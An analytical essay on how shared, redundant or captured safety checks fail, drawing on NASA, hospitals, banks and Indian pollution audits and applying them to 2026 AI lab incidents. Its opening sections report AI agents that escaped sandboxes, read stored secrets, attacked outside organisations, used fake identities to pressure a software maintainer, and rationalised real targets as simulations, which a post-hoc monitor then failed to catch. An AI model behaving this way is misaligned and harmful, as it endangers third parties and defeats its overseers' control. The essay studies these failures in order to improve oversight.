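The 30-minute rule is aimed at that kind of decision. During Columbia's last flight, managers wanted proof of danger before they would act. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can prove that the alarm is false. On 19 July, the first alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's systems. A pause half an hour after the alert would have come about two hours before the agents read them.

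The rule covers only the most severe alerts, so someone must first decide what counts as severe. This is difficult in a cybersecurity test, where the model is supposed to carry out attacks. Irregular found that existing monitoring tools flag most of what a model legitimately does in such a test. The on-call staff on 27 June might have called the scanning normal and dismissed the alert. The unfinished list of triggers should help. OpenAI says it will include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, which would have covered the sightings in both May and June.

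OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so they may be worse at detecting new kinds of misconduct.

The right to approve a restart may matter as much as the right to stop testing, because testing had resumed only four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed a similar decision about another model, which had got round its sandbox. The company had paused internal use of that model, then restored access weeks later with new monitoring. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that the company had no properly formalised standard for that decision.

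After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI restarted work more slowly. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that many research workloads involving cybersecurity or the Astra model were still on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. Some were resuming by 26 August. OpenAI was also worried about Astra's abilities, and it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

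### The UK institute's deliberate choice

In late July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models in its own environment. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. It had also arranged for the developers' misuse filters to be off.

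Agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

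The people running this test knew the connection was open and had chosen to allow it. The institute says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people), because that had not seemed necessary. In some runs it had set up the prompt wrongly, so the task appeared to have no permitted solution. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

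The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's clear public warning and two days after Anthropic stopped its own tests. The institute was still running tests with an open connection.

A division between teams helped the institute, because its security team, which was not running the test, noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluators began checking within minutes, and staff had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the security team was using general monitoring, and the behaviour had been going on for up to three days. The institute is now adding monitors that watch each test as it runs and can block actions. It is also adding finer controls on internet access, and evaluators will have to justify that access each time.

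In *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, the security newsletter Risky Bulletin said Anthropic and OpenAI were not at fault for what their models did in this test. That seems too generous. Leaving out the one Sol run, nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five, went out of bounds. Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. The tests were too different to compare their rates fairly, but one in five is far too often to put down to the test alone.

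### How much the division of labour explains

Dividing the work explains why nobody checked the connection at Irregular and why OpenAI took so long to understand what it was seeing, but not why the models attacked anyone. If the team that saw the forbidden access in May had also led the response in July, it would have had good reason to keep the tests paused. But the on-call staff on 27 June had most of the important facts and still let the run continue. Anthropic also found misconfigured sandboxes in its own internal evaluations, which involved no partner, although none of them led to damage outside.

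On 30 July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On 31 August, it revised that judgment and named two alignment failures as well as the operational one: the models had interpreted evidence in ways that allowed them to carry on, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims in July and had relied too heavily on Claude's written reasoning, which regularly described the real internet as a simulation.

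Researchers at Anthropic tested this by rerunning the models from points within the incidents and changing the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model kept attacking in most of the reruns, although it had seemed the best behaved of the three and Anthropic had cited its decision to stop as grounds for cautious optimism in July.

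The false statement in the prompt explains less than it first appeared to. A list of permitted targets might well have restrained Opus 4.7, but probably not Mythos 5.

A simple product shows how the environment and the model each contribute:

chance of harm = chance that the environment is open × chance that the model attacks if it is

In a simulated exercise based on these incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. If one exercise in 20 had an open connection, replacing Mythos 5 with a newer model would reduce the chance of harm from 4% to 1.5%. Keeping Mythos 5 but checking connections, so that only one exercise in 200 was open, would reduce it to 0.4%. At these invented rates of open connections, checking reduces the risk more. But the calculation leaves out the possibility that a model opens the environment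 itself, as OpenAI's agents did.

Faults in training and test design also contributed, most clearly at OpenAI. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had joined the board, usually after receiving an impossible task, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Many were trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, because they expected it to check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

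ExploitGym had said that some of its tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI investigated this after the incident. This may be another handoff gap, in which a caveat from a test's builders didn't affect how others ran it. But OpenAI also found that it had rewarded its model during training for cheating and for probing its surroundings, so even a fully informed test team would have received a model with those habits.

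Anthropic had similar trouble with its training tasks. By spring 2026 it was producing them faster than it could check them, so it froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks it was using. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false. To test the effect of such flaws, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty tasks. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems, while Anthropic's ordinary models did not behave as badly. Faulty tasks look like a good explanation for the recklessness but a weaker one for the self-deception, because Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5, and that behaviour had not become more common during training.

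Better protection would have limited the damage whatever the models were inclined to do. Anthropic admits it relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI had more layers but did not use them all in these tests. It later found that the instructions and software from its public products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems during ExploitGym.

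Relying on too few layers of protection was partly an organisational failure. Neither company had extended its existing monitors to all the tests in which it deliberately gave dangerous tasks to models with reduced guardrails. The people building the monitors had focused on other work, and the evaluators had trusted the sandbox.

Adding a monitor helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake as the model. Anthropic tested its new monitors on records of the three main incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen worked reliably. But one type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that the internet was only a simulation.

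## When several teams share a duty and none acts

Diffused responsibility occurs when several people share a duty and none of them does it because each relies on the others. In a handoff gap, the duty falls outside everyone's job. The failure to test Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster file from end to end was a handoff gap. It would have been diffused responsibility if the contractor and the navigators had both been told to run the test and each had skipped it, assuming the other would do it.

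Assigning the job to someone closes a handoff gap, but adding another person to a shared job may lead everyone already responsible for it to put in less effort.

### Many hands and redundant guards

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 essay on public officials. So many people contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson wanted to judge each official by what they did or failed to do, and to allow excuses such as ignorance and compulsion. He rejected the two usual answers, which are to blame the person at the top or to blame everyone.

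Ignorance would excuse many people in an AI company. An executive who approves an honest but mistaken risk report did not know about the mistake, and neither did the red team that attacked the wrong guardrails. Thompson was writing about blame after the event, but the problem also affects what people do beforehand, because someone who expects that nobody will trace a failure to any one person has less reason to prevent it.

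Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued that extra protection can make a system less safe. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) gives three reasons this could backfire. The first is common-mode error, in which one cause defeats several protections or an added protection becomes a danger itself, as when a new guard is secretly working for the terrorists. The second is social shirking, in which guards leave the work to each other. The third is overcompensation, in which managers who feel better protected take bigger risks.

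Redundancy could reduce safety in these ways, but how often it does is a separate question. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. A simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions about how guards behave, so the evidence on shirking has to come from studying people.

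### Experiments on shared checking

Psychologists call it "social loafing" when people put less effort into a task with others than they would alone. For example, people pull less hard on a rope when others are pulling too. According to research reviewed in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), loafing is worse when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a colleague is good at the task, and when people's contributions duplicate each other. A double check can easily meet all three conditions.

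In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants did several tasks at once, including checking an automated system's decisions in a simulated chemical plant. People who shared this task with a partner checked so much less than people who worked alone that the two partners together did not check significantly more decisions than one person did. Two older autopilot experiments found that pairs caught no more failures than individuals, although they did not measure effort directly.

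Cymek then ran two preregistered experiments on inspections done one after the other, and expected to find loafing in both. Participants searched 320 blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E. They could sharpen only a small area at a time by moving the mouse over it, which let the computer record how much of each image they examined and for how long. Only one image in ten contained an E. Some participants worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two.

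In the first experiment, with 60 people, the second inspector could not see what the first had found. In the second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first inspector but were placed by a script. The script marked every target correctly in the first three quarters of the images and none in the last quarter. This tested whether people who had learned to trust their colleague would still notice what the colleague missed.

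| Share of targets found | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, all images | 40% | 50% | 46% | 71% |
| Second experiment, last quarter | 36% | 44% | 34% | 67% |

The expected loafing did not appear in the first experiment. Inspectors in teams searched as much of each image as people working alone, and for about as long. Pairs found slightly more of the targets than the 64% or so that two people working alone would have found by pooling their results.

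In the second experiment, first inspectors spent 8.9 seconds on each image, second inspectors spent 7.0, and people working alone spent 7.6. The times for second inspectors and people working alone did not differ significantly, so the gap between first and second inspectors seems to come partly from first inspectors trying harder because a colleague would see their work.

These results are encouraging, but each group had only about 20 people, which is enough to detect a large effect and too few to detect a small one. The pairs in the second experiment were also artificial, since Cymek combined the results of real first inspectors with those of people who had been following the script. In both experiments, pairs raised more false alarms than individuals.

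In an earlier experiment by Cymek and Dietrich Manzey, second checkers who had two other tasks to do checked much less when they could see a reliable colleague's results, but did not loaf when they couldn't. Proofreaders in another study spent less time and missed more errors when they followed a reliable colleague, but not when they followed an unreliable one. These results suggest that the danger is greatest for a busy person who checks after somebody trustworthy. A senior reviewer at an AI company who reads a report by respected evaluators is in much the same position.

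Loafing can also be hard to see. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects on circuit boards, some alone and others after a robot had marked the boards. The robot missed five defects, all in the last quarter of the task. Students who followed the robot found an average of 3.3 of these, while those who worked alone found 4.2. Yet both groups searched nearly all of each board, took their time and reported trying hard. The students who followed the robot apparently paid less attention to what they looked at. A company that records only whether a reviewer opened a document, and for how long, would not detect this drop in attention.

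### Double-checking in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk medicines before giving them. Nurses often skip the second check, according to the review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*. The reasons it lists include interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. Even when both nurses sign, the second may have simply agreed with the first instead of working out the dose separately.

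*Opioid Room of Horrors* describes an exercise in which hospital staff had to prepare an opioid safely amid planted errors. They spotted or avoided a median of six of the eight hazards, but performed a median of one of the seven items in the double-check. Just under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% carried out any other item.

It is uncertain whether double-checking reduces mistakes. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a 30% lower risk of missed doses where staff double-checked, though staff may choose to double-check the prescriptions they are already most careful about. It also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that two checkers make fewer medication errors than one. Most of the studies in that review did not establish whether the checks were independent, so their results can't show whether double-checking is ineffective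 or the second check was not really done.

It is also uncertain whether a second radiologist improves breast-cancer screening, in this case because the evidence is mixed. In some studies Cymek reviewed, two radiologists detected slightly more cancers than one, while others found no difference or a gain that came with many more false alarms.

### How much two checkers can relax

Two careful checkers who each miss 10% of faults, independently of each other, let only 1% past both. Now suppose that each relaxes because of the other and misses 20%:

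0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

The relaxed pair lets through 4% of faults, which is four times as many as the careful pair but less than half as many as one careful checker. The pair does worse than the single checker only when each member misses more than √0.10, or about 32%, of faults. That threshold is lower when their misses are correlated, according to the formula given earlier for two checkers.

| Each checker misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, if the correlation is 0.3 |
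|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 4% | 8.8% |
| 22% | 4.8% | 10% |
| 32% | 10% | 17% |

If two checkers each miss 20% and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, together they do barely better than one careful person. They do worse once each misses more than 22%.

In the circuit-board experiment, the robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, and the students who followed it missed an average of 1.7 of the other five, so both missed 1.8% of all defects. If those students had searched as well as the ones who worked alone, the figure would have been 0.8%, so loafing roughly doubled the number of missed defects. Even with loafing, the robot and a student together missed far fewer defects than a student alone would have. Students working alone missed 16% of those five defects, and at that rate would have missed about 15 of the 96.

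Shirking alone therefore has to be severe before adding a second checker does harm, but it is more dangerous when both checkers relax at the same time. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults in quiet weeks and 50% in busy ones, and half of all weeks are busy. Each misses 30% on average, which is within the 32% limit. But together they let through 1% of faults in quiet weeks and 25% in busy ones, or 13% overall, so one checker who always missed 10% would do better. Evaluators and red teamers working towards the same release date are likely to be busy in the same weeks.

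The overcompensation Sagan describes could do more damage than shirking. If two relaxed checkers together miss 4% of dangerous systems where one careful checker missed 10%, managers would cancel the whole benefit by submitting 2.5 times as many dangerous systems for approval, even though neither checker did anything wrong.

### NASA's safety chief with four roles

Before the loss of Columbia, NASA's organisation chart showed shuttle safety staff at three levels. Johnson Space Center had a safety directorate, the shuttle program had a safety manager, and headquarters had a safety office that signed the certificate of flight readiness. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the chief of the Space Shuttle Division in Johnson's safety directorate held four roles across all three levels. At critical points in the safety process, this official could speak for all of them.

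The arrangement especially undermined the safety review that the division chief ran for headquarters before each launch. The chief also advised the shuttle program on safety, so the review required the chief to assess their own work independently. Launch approvals from different safety offices therefore included the same person's judgement more than once. The board called the position a "single point of failure".

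Some duties had too few people assigned to them, while others overlapped. NASA's inspector general had reported in 2001 that the division chief's job description was nearly identical to that of a manager in the shuttle program, although the two answered to different superiors. The board concluded that NASA had never clearly defined many of the shuttle's safety roles.

During Columbia's last flight, safety staff belonged to the team that analysed the foam strike, the engineering group that supported the flight, and the management team in charge of it, but they were largely silent in all three. The board's main explanation was that the safety organisation had no capability or resources independent of the shuttle program. Without their own analysis, safety staff would have had little basis for challenging anyone else's. Diffused responsibility is another possible explanation, since each had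 colleagues in other teams who might have spoken.

The decision to keep flying after the large foam loss of October 2002 is a clearer example of shared responsibility. Every organisation involved in a shuttle mission took part in the flight readiness review. At the review for the next mission, the manager of the tank project argued that it was safe to launch. Many people were entitled to challenge the argument, but nobody did. That flight landed safely, and nobody raised the foam loss at Columbia's review. While Columbia was in orbit, the head of the mission's management team looked up the earlier reasoning and admitted in an e-mail that it was "lousy".

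Members of the management team also felt pressure to keep quiet unless the discussion reached their own speciality. One office was responsible for the tank and another for the wing that its foam hit, so a specialist could reasonably think that the question belonged to somebody else. The Navy's nuclear reactor program requires its managers to critically examine an issue themselves if nobody at a meeting disagrees.

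The board warned NASA that "additional protective layers are not always the best choice". Redundant warning systems make an organisation more complex, which can cause failures that nobody foresaw. But the board did not oppose second checks, and in the same chapter it criticised NASA for cutting mandatory inspections by more than half, which left fewer workers to look at the shuttle a second or third time. Extra inspectors add information when they examine the hardware themselves, but an office that only passes on the first inspector's verdict adds mostly delay and false confidence.

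### Three lines of defence

Banks have tried to avoid this confusion by giving each layer of control a different job. In the "three lines of defence" model, the first line is the managers who run the business and are responsible for its risks. The second is risk and compliance specialists, who set limits, advise the managers and challenge them. The third is internal auditors, who report to the board on whether the first two are working.

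Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, proposed the model for AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). Research and product teams would be the first line, risk and compliance staff the second, and an internal audit team the third. Schuett argued that this could expose gaps in a company's handling of risk and help its board supervise the managers. The distinction is useful for an AI company because "safety team" can mean any of the three. Building guardrails is first-line work and deciding whether they are good enough is second-line work, so a person who does both is assessing their own work.

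Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which investigated the industry after a series of scandals, reported in 2013 that the three lines of defence had given banks a false sense of security. It said the system had blurred responsibilities and diluted accountability, and that risk, compliance and audit staff had lacked the standing to challenge the people who made the money. This meant that traders could leave risk to the risk department even though it could not overrule them.

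Defenders of the model answer that the commission was describing banks that had applied it badly. If second-line staff lack standing, they say, a bank should give them more, and if traders ignore risk, it should change what it pays them for. Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto took this view in a 2015 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements. They found poor incentives in the first line and too little independence and skill in the second. But they kept the model and proposed treating outside auditors and bank supervisors as a fourth line.

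This answer is reasonable but hard to test, because defenders of the model can blame any failure on bad application. If banks with strong incentives to follow the model kept applying it badly, that also counts against the model. Another problem with adding a fourth line is that the other three can then rely on it.

The commission itself proposed a remedy closer to Thompson's, in which banks would assign each important responsibility to a named senior person whom regulators could hold to account. Britain introduced such a system for banks in 2016. It works with any number of checkers and removes the excuse that somebody else had the duty. The named person also needs the authority to stop the work, because otherwise naming them only helps to assign blame afterwards.

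### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. The newspaper said OpenAI had made senior staff in existing teams responsible for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) repeated the report on 17 August.

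The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson told the technology site TNW that the company had not disbanded the team. The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that this denial does not contradict the Financial Times's description of who now does the work. The newspaper did not withdraw its story. It and OpenAI may be describing the same arrangement and disagreeing about whether it is still a team.

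There are good reasons to place risk owners inside other teams. A central group can end up filing warnings without acting on them, and may know less about a model than the people who train it. An engineer who is responsible for cyber risk and works beside the model's builders can change a design before it becomes hard to change. The embedded checkers of shuttle software had the same advantage.

The case against dividing the work, as TNW puts it, is that no single team has the whole picture any more. Regulators, reporters and OpenAI's own staff could ask what the Preparedness team had decided. They would find it harder to question several senior people whom the company has not named. Those people may also report to managers who want to release the product, which would make it harder for them to disagree.

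If the subject leaders answer to Jain for their risk judgements, one identifiable person can see the risks as a whole, and responsibility is not diffused at the top. It is diffused if they answer to product managers for pay and promotion and go to Jain only for advice. OpenAI's statement suggests that they answer to Jain but gives no detail. A single head of safety could also become overloaded or be the only person able to raise an objection, which was the problem with NASA's division chief.

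Dividing the work by subject creates another risk, even if the reporting line is sound. The attack on Hugging Face concerned both security staff and alignment researchers, so separate teams might each have left it to the other. Someone has to be responsible for problems that span subjects. The Safety Advisory Group could do this, but it depends on reports that other people write.

OpenAI's decision in August to slow work on Astra is weak evidence that the new arrangement can still produce caution. The decision came only weeks after the reported change, OpenAI has not said who made it, and much of the work behind it may predate the reorganisation. Before that change, according to TNW, OpenAI had already dissolved two safety teams and, in July, moved safety work back into its research organisation as its previous head of safety left. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness for about five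 months, moved to studying AI that improves itself. Frequent changes like these can diffuse responsibility whatever the final structure, because staff with a concern may not know who now handles it.

### Dismissed warnings at Anthropic

Anthropic used automated monitors to flag training tasks that were broken or that a model could cheat on, and a person then decided whether each flag was correct. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

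This second check works differently from the ones in the inspection experiments. There, a target counted as found if either inspector marked it. At Anthropic, a flawed task came out of training only if the monitor flagged it and the reviewer agreed. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of flawed tasks and the reviewer wrongly dismisses 10% of its correct flags. The share of flawed tasks that remains is

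1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19

With the monitor alone, 10% of the flawed tasks would remain in training. Adding the reviewer nearly doubles that number, even though the reviewer is right nine times out of ten. The reviewer serves a legitimate purpose, rescuing good tasks from false alarms, but is not a second layer of protection. OpenAI's on-call staff had the same power to overrule an alarm in June, when they let a test continue after an alert.

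Anthropic has not explained why the reviewers dismissed the flags. They may have relied on other safeguards to catch a bad task, which would be diffused responsibility. The volume of flawed tasks is at least as likely an explanation, since Anthropic says they were arriving faster than staff could filter or repair them. A tired reviewer who has seen many false alarms may dismiss a real one without expecting another safeguard to catch the problem.

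The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag and wants the people who own the training tasks to help make the monitors more precise. It could also require two reviewers to agree before dismissing a flag. If each reviewer wrongly dismissed 10% of correct flags, independently of the other, together they would dismiss only 1%, and the share of flawed tasks left in training would fall from 19% to about 11%. However, more good tasks would be held back, because a false alarm would stand unless both reviewers dismissed it.

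Both reviewers might still relax, and Anthropic would only find out by measuring. Airports insert fake weapons into some X-ray images of luggage, partly because people overlook things they rarely see. Anthropic could similarly mix tasks it knows are flawed into the reviewers' queue and record how many each reviewer dismisses.

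## Capture: when checkers depend on those they check

Capture means that a checker leans towards the verdict that suits the developers. This can happen even when the checker works alone and pays full attention. Clearer duties and more effort don't fix it, because a captured checker already knows who is responsible for the check and may be working hard at it.

Checkers can depend on those they check for budgets, careers, information or friendship. A program that pays for its own checking can buy less of it, or steer it away from awkward subjects. A safety engineer whose next job will come from the program has a reason to be agreeable. A checker with no laboratory or test data has to accept the developers' account, even if it seems doubtful. People who have worked side by side for years may find it painful to delay a colleague's launch.

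Checkers can be captured without being dishonest. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If so, telling checkers to be objective will achieve little.

Removing one form of dependence leaves the others in place. If headquarters took over a safety office's budget, the staff would no longer fear for their funding, but they would know no more about the hardware.

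### Telling capture from honest agreement

A checker who approves nearly everything may be captured, or may be looking at good work. Even a run of wrong approvals doesn't prove capture. Many people in the shuttle program sincerely believed that foam could not endanger a flight, and a fully independent safety officer could have believed it too.

The direction of a checker's errors helps distinguish capture from carelessness. A careless checker should err in both directions, while a captured one should err mostly in the client's favour, especially near a limit that matters. But a checker who shares the client's optimism will also make one-sided errors. Better evidence comes from cases where the checker's dependence on the client changes and little else does.

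Credit ratings offer one such comparison, because companies usually pay the agencies that rate their debt. Duflo and colleagues describe a study by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business to lose. Honest disagreement would not obviously produce this pattern, though companies that bring in a lot of business may also be harder to rate.

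### How NASA's programs bought their safety checks

After Challenger, NASA created a safety office at headquarters, but many of the people who oversaw safety worked at the field centers, and most of their funding did not come from that office. GAO's *Space Program Safety* (1990) put the budgets of the centers' safety offices at about $124 million for fiscal year 1990. More than 90% of this came from the projects they oversaw or from the headquarters offices that supervised those projects. At Marshall, the headquarters safety office supplied $1.1 million of the center's $13.4 million safety budget and reserved it for particular tasks.

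Safety officials at Johnson said the space station's project office had seriously underfunded their work and refused a request for more money. They kept a program they called "minimal" going with other funds they had some discretion over. Johnson's director of safety had warned headquarters in 1989 that "he who controls the funds also determines the content of the activity".

Yet GAO found no case of this funding making the safety work less effective. Safety managers at Goddard told GAO that they had no funding problems, and that project managers ought to pay for safety because they were responsible for it. NASA likewise feared that a central budget would encourage project managers to leave safety decisions to the safety office. It also thought that having to fight for money each year kept attention on the highest priorities.

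NASA's first point has some merit, since the previous section showed how a second checker can lead the first to relax. But it applies to the safety work that projects do themselves. GAO agreed that project managers should control the money for that work, which made up most of the $500 million NASA planned to spend on safety and quality that year. It objected only to them controlling the much smaller sum for overseeing their own performance, but NASA kept that arrangement.

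In 1990, GAO found that the funding of NASA's safety offices limited their independence and might one day reduce their effectiveness. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later attributed a harsher conclusion to GAO, that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization". GAO was reporting the Rogers Commission's verdict on NASA before Challenger.

Other reviewers in these years were fairly positive. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP), which Congress created after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, thought the new headquarters office had "come a long way" towards independence, though it said future success would depend on support from NASA's managers. GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1996) found an open culture that encouraged people to discuss safety concerns and take them to higher managers, and most of the staff agreed.

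In late 1999, after several close calls, a team led by Henry McDonald examined the shuttle's systems and maintenance at NASA's request. The *Shuttle Independent Assessment Team Report* (2000) praises the workforce's skill and dedication. But the team thought that the wish to save money was eroding the way NASA managed risk. NASA had cut safety staff and removed or weakened valuable checks, and the team wanted the safety organisation to become an independent overseer again instead of "simply a 'safety auditor'".

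McDonald's team also recommended that ASAP change its members more often to keep an independent perspective. Members who serve for a long time gain knowledge, but they can also grow comfortable with the people they advise. ASAP had concluded in 1996 that the shuttle's new operating contract created no unacceptable risks. That conclusion may have been right on the evidence ASAP had, so it is a reason for concern about closeness but not proof of it.

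The shuttle program paid for safety checking that was not independent of it, yet it still did not get all the help it needed. The NASA Office of Inspector General's audit *Space Shuttle Program Management Safety Observations* (2001) reported that the program was giving Johnson's safety office $13 million a year, though the program could produce no documents for that figure. The office had 22 civil servants and 120 contractors working on the shuttle, but it was failing to give the program's own safety manager the support required to oversee United Space Alliance, the main contractor.

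### Why the headquarters office was not a cure

The new headquarters office changed whom NASA's top safety official reported to but left most other forms of dependence in place. The Rogers Commission had wanted this official to have direct authority over safety throughout the agency. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the official was responsible for policy, advice, coordination and budgets, but not for carrying out the safety work (finding F7.4-1).

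Finding F7.4-2 was that the safety offices supporting the shuttle program depended largely on it for money, which weakened their standing as independent advisers. According to F7.4-12, this dependence also limited their ability to oversee operations and to tell the rest of NASA about possible problems. A program's funding affected how much safety work it could "buy" from a center, so safety experts depended for their livelihoods on the programs they oversaw.

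The board also found signs of the other channels. Safety staff lacked their own analysis, and NASA had placed quality inspectors at Kennedy Space Center inside the organisation that prepared shuttles for launch, which raised the risk that the inspectors would become too "familiar" with the work. Safety careers had also lost prestige, so ambitious engineers had less reason to choose them.

The board's evidence is good evidence that the safety staff were dependent, but weaker evidence that dependence kept them quiet about the foam, because the shuttle program had no separately funded safety office on the same flight to compare them with. Dependence probably made it less likely that anyone would challenge the shared belief that foam was harmless, but we can't separate its effect from that of the belief itself using the board's evidence.

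### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment with pollution auditors in India comes much closer to isolating the effect of dependence. In the state of Gujarat, certain factories that could pollute heavily had to hire private auditors, who measured the factories' pollution in three seasons each year and reported to the state regulator.

The system had respectable safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But plants could choose their auditors, and an auditor known to be lenient could expect more work. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, cost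 about 40,000.

Working with the regulator, the researchers studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. They randomly chose about half the plants for a new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

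Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, where the auditors had no warning that this might happen. For one pollutant, soot and dust from boiler chimneys, the auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had placed 73% of plants just inside the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, while the colleges found only 19% there.

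The table covers all the pollutants in these repeated measurements. The last row is calculated from the first two, assuming that auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Researchers assigned and paid the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
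| Chance that a reported pass was genuine | 66% | 92% |

Under the old system, the regulator learned very little from a pass. A reading had a 56% chance of being within the limit, and a pass raised that only to 66%. Under the new system, false passes fell by about 80%, but some remained, and auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just inside the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system, in which the plant no longer hired it. So the improvement did not come merely from attracting more honest or more skilful firms. Comparing each firm's reports directly with the colleges' measurements gives weaker evidence. The result points the same way, but it is based on far fewer readings and could be due to chance.

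### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings cuts the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11, which is only just distinguishable from zero. The researchers had reason to think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had histories of violations and their other samples were also bad. But the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

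The regulator's habits help explain why the dirtiest plants improved most. It threatened to close a plant, or ordered its power cut off, in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a reading was above ten times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed plants' behavior mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. Even a fully independent AI evaluator would change little if executives ignored its results.

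The experiment tested several changes together, so it cannot show how much central payment achieved by itself. Duflo and colleagues doubted that higher pay alone would have helped, because auditors could have kept the extra money and carried on as before. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, although the researchers did not randomise its timing. GAO had asked NASA to change only the source of the money. The Gujarat results support that change alone less directly than they support changing the source of the money while also choosing the checkers independently and repeating some of their work.

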